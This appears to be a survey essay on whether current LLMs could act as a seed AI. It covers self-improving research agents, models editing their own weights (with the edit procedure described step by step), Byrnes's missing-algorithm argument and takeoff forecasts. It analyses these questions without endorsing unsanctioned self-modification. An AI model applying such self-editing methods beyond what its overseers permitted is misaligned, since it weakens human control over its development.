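*递归自我改进* (2026), a survey from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a more ambitious system called AIDE², an AI research agent that researches its own program. It proposes a change, makes it and tries out the new version on research tasks. Hidden tests determine whether the change stays, and the new version then does the next round of research. In eight days the system found seven successive improvements to its search strategy, memory and handling of long contexts. On four benchmarks that it hadn't practised on, the final agent matched or beat a research agent that people had engineered for production.

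AIDE² is better evidence than AlphaEvolve that the ability to improve can itself improve, because the loop depends on skill at research. However, its network was still fixed, and people chose its tasks. Seven improvements in a row also don't show that growth was speeding up, since that would require later improvements to come faster or be larger than earlier ones.

These systems avoid the cost of retraining but not the cost of testing. According to Huxiu, verification accounts for between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. Another system in the survey, ELITE, saves money by comparing the code of different versions and combining compatible changes, without running each version on the benchmark. It raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison but took nearly nine times as long.

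### Reading and editing the weights

The third premise looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into simpler pieces. It identified some of the algorithms in them and changed the model's behaviour by editing the pieces, with no training.

In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had an LLM do this kind of work. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the roughly 800 million weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and to the model's answers to practice problems. Astra found that the small model often repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. It traced the repetition to a pattern in two layers and corrected it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500,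 a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

The edit did not teach the model any mathematics. The Russian news report *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) says the researchers also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in this way, and found no significant gain. Gemma's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

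It is also unclear how far Astra understood what it was editing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an editor may find a successful change by trying things until one works. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) cites an audit in which LLMs inspecting small image networks relied largely on arithmetic on the outermost layers and on what they remembered about common datasets. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests that Astra could probably make its edits only because its training had included human experiments of the same kind. The models it edited were also thousands of times smaller than Astra, whereas a seed AI would have to understand something its own size.

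Broader tests suggest that the ability is patchy. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested LLMs on 42 tasks involving networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The best models could read small networks and write weights for simple controllers. They couldn't yet repair language models, or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Astra's success with Qwen may therefore owe a lot to Qwen having one conspicuous fault.

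Even successful editing may not be better than ordinary training. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), frontier LLMs edited weaker models to perform new tasks. The finished edits worked about as well as further training, and the paper concludes that editing adds "legibility, not accuracy".

### A model that edited itself

Later the same month, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model work on its own weights. They used Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion. In the first session that produced an edit, the procedure went like this:

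1. The model received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. About 80% had run out of room, but 96% of the finished ones were right.
2. It wrote code to read and change its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times, but the researchers blocked all ordinary training.
3. It looked at its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, and worked out the average difference between answers that finished and answers that didn't. This gave it a direction, u.
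4. It weakened that direction slightly in one layer.
5. It compared the edited and unedited versions on the same problems, using the same random seeds, and kept the edit.

The formula for the edit was:

new W = W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

Here W is a matrix that produces the layer's output, and u is a column of numbers scaled to length 1. The formula reduces the matrix's output along u by 5%. The model had first tried editing later layers, where the difference was larger, but those edits made the model worse. The edit to layer 8 raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

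In another series of eight sessions, the researchers' software checked each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted edits in three. Those edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points, and the smallest gain was not statistically significant. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers reached the length limit.

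Fan and colleagues write that the model "keeps getting better", since each edit it submitted was better than the one before. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, as The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out. The same model made the first and eighth attempts, so its ability to improve itself had not improved. People had also provided the problems, the tests and a ready-made function for weakening a direction. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes a loop that would be recursive, because a small model uses its current weights both to solve problems and to propose edits. Each edit it keeps therefore affects how it proposes the next.

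Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one of the copy's matrices with strong random noise, after which the copy solved no problems. They then told the intact model only that some of the copy's values were corrupt. It found a matrix with a weight 1,397 times as large as the typical weight there, and reduced the extreme values. The repaired copy solved 33% of new problems, compared with 58.5% for the intact model.

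The model found the right matrix, but it also altered 19 others. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55%. The other 19 changes were therefore unnecessary and together made the result worse, and the model submitted the repair without discovering this. Its success in locating the fault doesn't show that it could design a better network.

The smaller Qwen models had the same tools and did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion withdrew edits that had ruined it, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The experiment covered only one family of models, and The Rio Times could find no replication of it in late November. If the result holds up, how opaque weights are depends partly on how capable the reader is. The third premise would then be roughly true of most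 present models, but we could not infer from it what a larger trained network could do.

### A threshold of self-reference

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives a more theoretical reason to doubt that present LLMs could be seeds. It begins with the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought about machines that build machines in the late 1940s. He believed that machines below a critical level of complication can only build machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build others at least as complicated as themselves. His self-reproducing machine carried a description of itself, which it used as building instructions and also copied for its offspring.

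Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which they call introspection. They mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation, with no implication that it is conscious. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, for any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, some program e behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f makes from it.
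2. It follows that a program can obtain its own complete text and simulate itself for a limited number of steps.
3. Someone could add a part that scores the simulation and a part that modifies the text, so that the program produces its own successor, which does the same again.
4. A system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this sort of architecture.
5. Present LLMs don't have it, since they lack full access to their own workings.

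The theorem is solid, and Zhang and colleagues show that their construction can be made equivalent to a Gödel machine. But they call the fourth step a conjecture, and the fifth is a judgement about present systems. They also acknowledge that meeting the condition would not guarantee improvement. No general procedure can determine whether a modification is an improvement, so a system with perfect access to itself could still make itself worse.

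Their empirical argument is that present systems soon stop improving. LLMs that criticise and revise their own answers level off after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often fail to correct their reasoning. Zhang and colleagues adopt Yampolskiy's distinction between weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method, and strong self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve. They count virtually all present systems as weak. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify as weak, because its agents apparently did get somewhat better at producing agents.

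When an LLM grades its own answers, its improvement may level off because the feedback is poor rather than because it lacks introspection. AlphaZero had no description of itself either, but its feedback was exact and it kept improving.

The fifth step also depends on what we count as the system. A bare LLM cannot inspect its weights, but an agent consisting of an LLM and a scaffold can open the file that contains them and run a copy, which simulates the network as accurately as needed. Fan and colleagues gave all four Qwen models this kind of access, and only the largest could do anything useful with it, so any threshold here seems to be one of skill.

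An AI also does not need to simulate itself to build a better one. The researchers who designed today's networks had no complete description of their own brains, and an AI could likewise design its successor by changing the training code without fully understanding its own weights.

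## The argument that deep learning lacks a core algorithm

An AI that designs its successor by editing training code will probably produce another network of much the same kind. That won't lead far if deep learning as people now practise it is the wrong kind of method. Steven Byrnes, who argued with Christiano about revenue, thinks it is. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that superintelligence will come from a learning algorithm nobody has discovered yet. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. His argument goes roughly like this:

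1. The human brain shows that there is a fairly simple, general learning algorithm that can do everything people do.
2. LLMs do not have this algorithm, and further training won't give it to them.
3. LLMs get most of their ability from imitating human text, so human knowledge sets a ceiling on what they can do.
4. The missing algorithm will need very little computation.
5. Once it does anything impressive, it will need very little further research to reach superintelligence.
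6. So the costs and the rate of progress of LLMs tell us almost nothing about the AI that matters.

Byrnes doesn't defend the second premise in the essay. He writes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, whatever training or tools people add, but says that he won't argue for this there and that we will probably find out soon. He does argue that if LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm, the future looks very different from what most AI researchers expect.

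### The brain as proof that the algorithm exists

The cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and learns vision, language, movement and science. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the algorithm works, but none has led to a program that can do what a cortex does.

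Some neuroscientists would reject this picture of the cortex, but Byrnes has a second argument that doesn't depend on it. The instructions for building a brain must fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with survival on the African savannah.

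If an AI had such an algorithm, nobody would need to adapt it to each new job. Economists tend to expect that people will have to write good software for robots, and believers in LLMs expect that AIs will write it. Byrnes expects an AI that already is good software for robots, because a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours. By contrast, he thought in 2025 that LLMs could do parts of the work of founding a company, but could not grow one to a billion dollars a year without people stepping in to keep the project on track.

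The brain proves that some physical system can do all this, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple in the sense Byrnes needs. An algorithm with a short description can still be very hard to find. A short description also doesn't set brains apart from LLMs, whose training code is short and general and also starts from random weights. One researcher who replied to the essay said that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, but that getting from that core to present systems still took many years of work.

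Another reader argued that because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separate innovations, perhaps twenty, and an AI with only some of them should already be useful. The reader granted that one innovation might account for most of the value, so the argument doesn't refute Byrnes. But it makes a long series of partial successes more likely than Byrnes allows.

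### Why the curves of LLMs would not carry over

An LLM's error falls fairly regularly as developers use more computation to train it, and many forecasts extend this curve. Byrnes considers the curve irrelevant to the AI he expects, because each learning algorithm has its own curve. He cites a 2020 comparison of transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, with LSTMs, an older type. Researchers plotted the error of both against size and got different curves.

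Experience with LLMs lets us estimate how their performance depends on the amount of computation they use. We can use that estimate to forecast how well the undiscovered algorithm would perform only if we have some reason to think its performance depends on computation in a similar way. If the new AI learns with a completely different algorithm, we have no such reason, and a disappointing LLM that cost a billion dollars to train would not show that human-level AI needs two billion.

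Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a good home computer, will be enough to run an AI at human level and human speed, and even to train it from nothing. He puts the training at a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new AI would take about 2 × 10²². He expects researchers in practice to use something like ten H100s, the chips common in data centres. At their peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each, that would take

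2 × 10²² ÷ (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 23 days, which fits his guess that training will take "maybe a couple weeks". His numbers agree with one another, but they all rest on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he defends those elsewhere.

The comparison with LSTMs shows that two algorithms can have different scaling curves, which makes it risky to extrapolate from one to the other, but it doesn't show that the next algorithm will be a thousand times more efficient. Both types of network also got better as they grew, and a new algorithm may well do the same.

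The researcher who mentioned the 30-page guide accepted that the new algorithm might eventually run on very little hardware, but thought its first working version would be inefficient. It might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, so someone with a huge cluster of chips would get it to work first. A company would use such a cluster to train a system that could do large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

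I find this reply convincing about the order of events, since the first versions of a technique are rarely the most efficient.

 

It also means that the supply of chips, which limits LLM companies today, would matter again for as long as the algorithm stayed inefficient. The data centres that companies have built for LLMs would ease that limit, so the new AI might benefit from LLM hardware even if it had nothing else in common with LLMs.

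### From first signs to superintelligence

Byrnes estimates that the new method will need 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to reaching superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a forecast of a takeoff based on LLMs, estimates millions of person-years for the same progress. The estimates differ because he thinks the two kinds of AI learn differently.

An LLM gets impressive early because it copies what people have already worked out, while an AI without imitation has to work everything out for itself and so looks useless for a long time. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language, but an LLM trained on data with no grammatical text would never produce any. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that might stop a brain-like AI from becoming superintelligent would already stop it from learning language or doing useful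 intellectual work. Once researchers have overcome those obstacles, they can give the AI more neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn. If they get stuck on a detail, they can look for the answer in some 100,000 papers about the brain.

He therefore expects the transition to superintelligence to take at most two years. It might take less than a week, if a single training run passes both points in that time.

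The philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula from 2014 shows how this differs from other accounts of a fast takeoff:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs think that recalcitrance is high and rising but that AIs will do so much research that progress speeds up anyway. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right algorithm, so a small group of people could do the work.

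Byrnes's fast takeoff scenario doesn't need recursive self-improvement. He expects that AIs could improve themselves at some stage, but that this would only shorten the last part of a short process. He thinks that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too, so he says Yudkowsky put too much weight on AI research. The AI Byrnes describes would not start as a seed AI, because people would do most of the designing, but it could become one later.

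Byrnes's model for this is AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little to go far beyond it. AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, partly supports him. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. But the final version used a larger network and trained for much longer. The researcher who replied to Byrnes estimated that going from skilled to far superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more computation. He added that computer chess and Go had taken many years to get through the range of human skill.

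Byrnes compares those earlier Go programs to LLMs, and AlphaGo and its successors to the new algorithm. The researcher pointed out that the earlier programs played quite well before AlphaGo arrived, so the analogy implies that LLMs should be able to do a substantial share of human work before the new algorithm overtakes them. People in that world would be much less surprised by superintelligence than people in the one Byrnes describes.

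### Whether someone would have found it already

Companies have spent many billions of dollars on AI, and an algorithm that beats LLMs while running on a home computer would be worth a fortune, so why has nobody found one? Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive through a sudden breakthrough that could have happened years earlier, but he gives some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody has proved it despite a million-dollar prize, but the proof might still turn out to be elegant.

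The suitcase is a poor comparison, since few people were trying to improve suitcases and a great many are trying to improve AI. The Riemann hypothesis is a better one because it shows that effort and money don't guarantee a solution, even if a short one exists. But it gives no reason to think that a simple algorithm for AI exists, and each year of unsuccessful search makes it a little less likely that the algorithm is both simple and within reach. Byrnes himself guesses that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years, and he doesn't rule out longer.

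### Whether imitation would smooth the change

Even if the new algorithm doesn't need imitation, developers could add some. Human brains can't train on most of the world's writing, and an early brain-like AI might do much better if it could. Companies could also combine the new algorithm with LLMs. The combination would be useful before the algorithm was complete, and progress would then look like present trends continuing, perhaps more steeply.

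Byrnes replies that LLMs imitate by turning each predicted word directly into output, which people don't do. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she says "huh?". If a device in her brain instead made her repeat whatever she had heard Bob say in the same situation, Byrnes thinks she would learn less. Being able to predict what Bob would say is useful to her, but it is a different ability from repeating it.

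The example counts against a crude combination of the two methods. But LLMs also pick up things from programs on the internet that help them with quite different tasks, so they must be learning more than phrases to repeat. Developers could use imitation in other ways too, such as having an LLM write explanations for the new AI, set it problems or answer its questions. Whether this would make the change more gradual depends on whether an incomplete version of the new algorithm can do anything useful. If it can't, just as a steam engine can't run without an essential part, the LLM's help would make no difference.

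### How much comes from imitation

Any defense of the premise about imitation must also account for reinforcement learning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that LLMs trained on problems with automatically checkable answers "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into smaller steps and going back to try something else.

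In 2026 Byrnes responded with *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He agrees that reinforcement learning is very important in practice, but argues that its contribution is far smaller than that of imitation. A network can learn from every word of ordinary text, while a long attempt in reinforcement learning may yield only a single score. He estimates that reinforcement learning might supply only 0.01% of the information a model takes in, even if it used half the computation.

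He also measures the contributions in "bits of selection", the number of times the probability of success doubles:

bits = log₂(probability after ÷ probability before)

In his made-up example, imitation raises a random network's chance of doing a task to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. If the initial chance is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, imitation contributes about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10.

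This shows how much of a model's learning comes from imitation, but some bits matter more than others. One reader observed that a model needs many bits to store facts such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, and perhaps very few for a better general way of reasoning. The program for reinforcement learning itself takes only about 500 lines. The question of a ceiling depends on whether the last ten bits give the model abilities it couldn't get from human text, and we can't tell that from the total number of bits.

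*Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a review of research on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, describes an experiment that compared models before and after this training. The trained models gave correct answers more often, but with about 1,000 attempts at each problem, the original models solved more of the problems at least once. The training had apparently made the models more reliable at things they could already do. Another group used interpretability tools and found that the training mostly taught models when to use reasoning strategies they had learned from text.

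Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 after training a model for longer. They reported tasks on which the original model failed however many times it tried and the trained one succeeded. Byrnes, who says he only skimmed the paper, doubts that this shows a new ability. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 95%. The chance of getting all 20 right changes as follows:

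- before training: 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰
- after training: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The original model would never succeed in any number of attempts that researchers could afford, although it could take every step.

The arithmetic is right, but it supports the opposing view at least as much. A mathematician's new proof also consists of steps that other mathematicians could have taken. If training can make a combination that would never have occurred appear a third of the time, it can produce results that nobody has written down, whether we say it created the ability or brought it out. Most of these experiments used small or old models, as Byrnes acknowledges, so they are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

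### New mathematics and the ceiling

In 2025 Byrnes described the ceiling for LLMs as existing human knowledge, and said it was unclear how to make them much better beyond that point. If this meant LLMs could not discover anything new, it was wrong, because they have since produced new mathematics, including results on two well-known conjectures. Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Jacobian conjecture concerns when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed by another such map.

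Byrnes accepts these results but gives them little weight. In a discussion under his 2026 post, he said that mathematicians learn something new from them only in the sense that he does when someone tells him their name. In his view, those with the right background can quickly understand the solution using concepts they already have. He was thinking mainly of the unit distance result, because the model's reasoning on the Jacobian conjecture had not been released and mathematicians were still puzzled about how it found the answer.

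Byrnes points to the two centuries in which mathematicians developed number theory as far as the Langlands programme, a large set of connections between distant parts of mathematics. AlphaZero did something similar for Go when it surpassed centuries of human play in 72 hours. Byrnes says that reinforcement learning on LLMs does nothing like that, and that LLMs absorb what people have built and add a little to it.

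A reader answered that most mathematical discoveries are small new ideas that rearrange familiar ones. If so, LLMs are doing what most mathematicians do. Byrnes replied that this is true only of small enough steps, and that many steps together produce concepts a beginner could not recognise. Another reader objected that Go is a bad standard, because few other fields have such exact rules and quick feedback.

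The proposed limit on LLMs has therefore moved from human knowledge itself to roughly how far one can get beyond it without building many layers of new concepts. This limit is more plausible but harder to test. Byrnes says he finds it tricky to turn it into concrete predictions about what future LLMs will or won't do.

He came closest in a conversation with the podcaster Liron Shapira in February 2026. He no longer said that LLMs would "plateau", since chess programs keep improving at chess without becoming good at anything else. He admitted that he would probably have been surprised, had anyone made him guess, by how much LLMs can do. Their success at Olympiad mathematics didn't change his mind, because tens of thousands of such problems are in print and there are only so many techniques for solving them. He then described some things he thought LLMs could not do:

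- If he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, a coding agent would be worse at using it than he would.
- An LLM might invent one new mathematical concept, but it could not spend months building further concepts on top of it.
- Millions of LLMs in a sealed box, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data, would not develop science and technology over thousands of years as people did.

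Shapira objected that everything resembles everything else at some level. Every proof, for example, uses the same few rules of inference. Someone can therefore always explain a success by its similarity to the training data. This objection is fair for the Olympiad result, which Byrnes explained after the fact. It is less fair for the private programming language, which somebody could try, unlike the sealed box experiment.

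All three examples rest on a claim about where an LLM keeps what it learns. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, which normally stay fixed. While working, it can put new ideas only into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Byrnes thinks open-ended discovery requires weights that keep changing as good new ideas come in, a point he put into the title of another post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. A reader there replied that continual learning for LLMs was making good progress, and cited a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI that immediately updates a model's weights from a document.

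*Self-Adapting Language Models* also showed that updating the weights is possible. Byrnes's argument depends on the stronger claim that such updates will not add up to years of original work. If they did, he told Shapira, the result would behave less like the LLMs we know and more like the ruthless AI he fears. So he might regard such a system as a new kind of AI, while others would call it an improved LLM. The label hardly matters to the question of seed AI, because present systems would have led to it under either name.

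### Other accounts of what is missing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another AI safety researcher, thinks LLMs lack understanding, especially the ability to form new concepts. In a discussion of his *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he proposed training an LLM on data with every mention of angular momentum removed. He would be impressed if it could then answer questions about angular momentum after a few examples and some time to think. He later called the example confused, because physicists worked with angular momentum long before they had all the mathematics now associated with it, and it is unclear what one would have to remove from the data. He would still be alarmed by an AI that produced concepts as often as a human scientist does and of the same quality.

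His conclusion is more modest than Byrnes's. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he set out to argue only that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years. One reader of the earlier post thought new concepts matter less than he supposes, because people rarely invent powerful ones and an AI that was very good at using the concepts already in books might be able to start improving itself without inventing any. This is a serious objection to using his argument to rule out LLMs as a seed AI, since the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its agents with ideas that any experienced programmer would know.

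Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, also doubts that LLMs will lead to human-level AI, but he has never objected to learning by prediction. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning to predict is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* points out that LLM training later fit this picture rather well. LeCun criticizes LLMs for predicting words. His own proposal, JEPA, predicts abstract features of a situation, which an AI could use for planning. Since he disagrees about what a network should learn to predict, much of the experience with LLMs, including with large training runs, could carry over to JEPA. He also doesn't share Byrnes's expectation of a sudden and dangerous takeoff.

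In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make a more mathematical argument about what happens when human text runs out and a model trains on its own output. They begin by observing that if a successor learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training makes it an exact copy. Imperfect training makes it different but not necessarily better, and rare kinds of output tend to disappear over the generations.

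The picture changes if some information comes from outside. Let Q be the model's distribution of outputs and P the distribution it ought to have, and suppose each round mixes in a share α of P:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × P

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, about 12% of the original error is left after 20 rounds. The error can still go to zero if α itself shrinks towards zero. For example, if α is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, 1/(t + 1) of the original error is left after t rounds. So a self-improving AI would need something that can prove it wrong, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a measurement, but it would not need a steady supply of human text.

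Zenil and colleagues also tested whether LLMs approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. They gave 26 models sequences of digits from a set of 177,591 small programs, and compared the models with a simple rule that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that gives this rule a tenth of its weight can fall behind it by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. This is evidence against the idea that training on text automatically produces an ideal learner, but the models had at most 35 billion parameters, so it is only weak evidence about the largest ones.

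Zenil and colleagues argue in the paper's subtitle that self-improvement and the Singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis", by which they mean building explicit programs, equations or theories and testing them. A neural network that does this meets their condition. They say that frontier systems such as Fable and Astra already incorporate such synthesis and are no longer purely statistical LLMs. Their argument therefore rules out self-improvement by a model that only studies its own output. It does not apply to AlphaEvolve or AIDE², which used tests to decide which changes to keep.

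## Whether deep-learning systems could invent a different kind of AI

Suppose Byrnes is right that superintelligence needs an algorithm nobody has discovered. Someone still has to discover it, and LLMs might help, or might even do it themselves. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A seed AI needs a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.
2. Looking for one is AI research.
3. AI systems will become good enough at AI research to find it, perhaps before people do.
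4. So deep learning can lead to a seed AI even if no deep-learning system could be one.

Another version doesn't require AI systems to do any research. People find the algorithm, and AI companies switch to it quickly because they already have the chips and money from their LLM business.

### Alexander's estimate

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, relies mostly on the version about companies. He is answering people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and so must be a long way off. He accepts for the sake of argument that it needs one, and asks how different the new paradigm would have to be. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one. If LLMs went wrong with the transformer, which dates from 2017, researchers need another advance of that size, and if LLMs went wrong with modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, researchers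 need a bigger one.

To estimate how long this will take, Alexander uses Lindy's law, which the American journalist Albert Goldman came up with about 60 years ago, according to *Lindy’s Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025). The law holds that the longer an idea or technology has lasted, the longer we should expect it to last. The transformer is nine years old, so we should expect to wait about nine more years for an equally important advance, and 16 for one as important as deep learning.

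Alexander also puts the chance of an advance like the transformer within three years at 25%, and gives the same chance of one like deep learning within five. He offers no formula, but a simple one reproduces his numbers. Suppose the present is a random moment in the transformer's time as the leading design. The fraction of that time already past is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. For the transformer to last at least y more years, the nine years so far must make up at most 9 ÷ (9 + y) of the whole, so

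P(no successor within y years) = 9 ÷ (9 + y)

With y = 3 this is 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor. With y = 9 the chance is 50%. Alexander points out that three to five years is about as long as many believers in LLMs expect AGI to take, so the need for a new paradigm is no reason to stop worrying.

That conclusion is reasonable if the formula is, but the formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be longer than 27 years. This makes it hard to accept his further claim that extrapolating from LLMs is the best way to forecast AI progress even if AGI needs something else.

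*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, an online essay, mentions another weakness of the rule: somebody has to decide what "the thing" is. Alexander's list of landmarks includes models that reason in text before they answer, from 2024, and neural networks, from the 1950s. If AGI needs only an advance like the reasoning models, the rule gives a 25% chance of it within eight months. If it needs something as new as neural networks were, the rule takes more than 20 years to reach the same chance.

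The rule also estimates when researchers will find something as important as the transformer. In Byrnes's view, the transformer didn't supply the missing algorithm for AGI, so another advance of that size might not either.

Alexander considers the objection that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI has gained researchers unusually fast and that AI systems will soon join them, so he regards the Lindy figures as an upper limit on the wait. Part of this reply depends on AI systems being able to do the research.

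He then argues that switching would take companies little time. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could soon train a model the size of a human brain. He doesn't expect companies to take that risk while LLMs still improve with scale. If the improvement stopped, he thinks there would be "a few months of confusion" while companies tried the proposals they already had, and progress would then continue from where LLMs left off.

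He is probably right about the hardware, provided the new algorithm suits the chips that companies have bought. The few months of confusion are harder to believe, because one of the existing proposals would have to work, and no existing theory of the cortex has worked so far. With more money, companies could test these theories faster, but the right one may not be among them. If companies neglect the alternatives for as long as LLMs keep improving, the success of LLMs is delaying the discovery.

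### Byrnes's two answers

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes discusses the scenario in which LLMs discover the new method, which he doesn't expect to happen. He writes that LLMs will probably help people find it, but so do Google and PyTorch, a library for programming neural networks, and he doesn't think LLMs are fundamentally different from these tools. Even if LLMs found the method almost by themselves, he isn't sure he would care. Most safety researchers already work on the problems that come before the discovery, which he considers lesser ones, and he wants to discuss what happens afterwards.

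This is a sensible way for Byrnes to choose what to work on, but it doesn't make LLMs irrelevant to a seed AI. If LLMs find the algorithm, their progress is evidence about when it will arrive. They would also change the world it arrives in. Byrnes expects the new AI to appear in an "utterly unprepared world", but a company whose LLMs could make such a discovery would presumably have used them for a lot of other research first.

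PyTorch runs the experiments researchers program, but it does not propose hypotheses or judge whether an approach is hopeless. If LLMs can do these things well, they are more than tools like PyTorch. Byrnes told Liron Shapira in 2026 that LLMs struggle more the further they get from anything people have done or written about. Several recent experiments provide evidence on whether he is right.

### Questions whose answers nobody had published

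In 2025 one of three papers written by an AI system, AI Scientist-v2, passed peer review at a conference workshop, scoring above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues consider this weak evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

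They therefore designed what they call a shadow evaluation:

1. They found two teams with papers under submission to NeurIPS 2026 that were not yet public, so an AI could not have memorised the findings or looked them up.
2. The teams wrote out their research questions without hinting at promising approaches.
3. An agent received one question, six days, $3,000 of credits for running its own model, further credits for GPUs, and access to the web.
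4. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference.
5. Authors of the original paper graded the result.

One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed GPU machines, although nine of the eleven coauthors whom the team surveyed beforehand had predicted errors that the agents could not resolve. The agents' first ideas were also good. Both graders found them similar to their own initial ideas, and the persona paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark for any aspect of the work.

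The agents' problems began when an idea failed its first test. The agent with the question about tables considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It had tested them on data it had artificially altered, and it then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". The other agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

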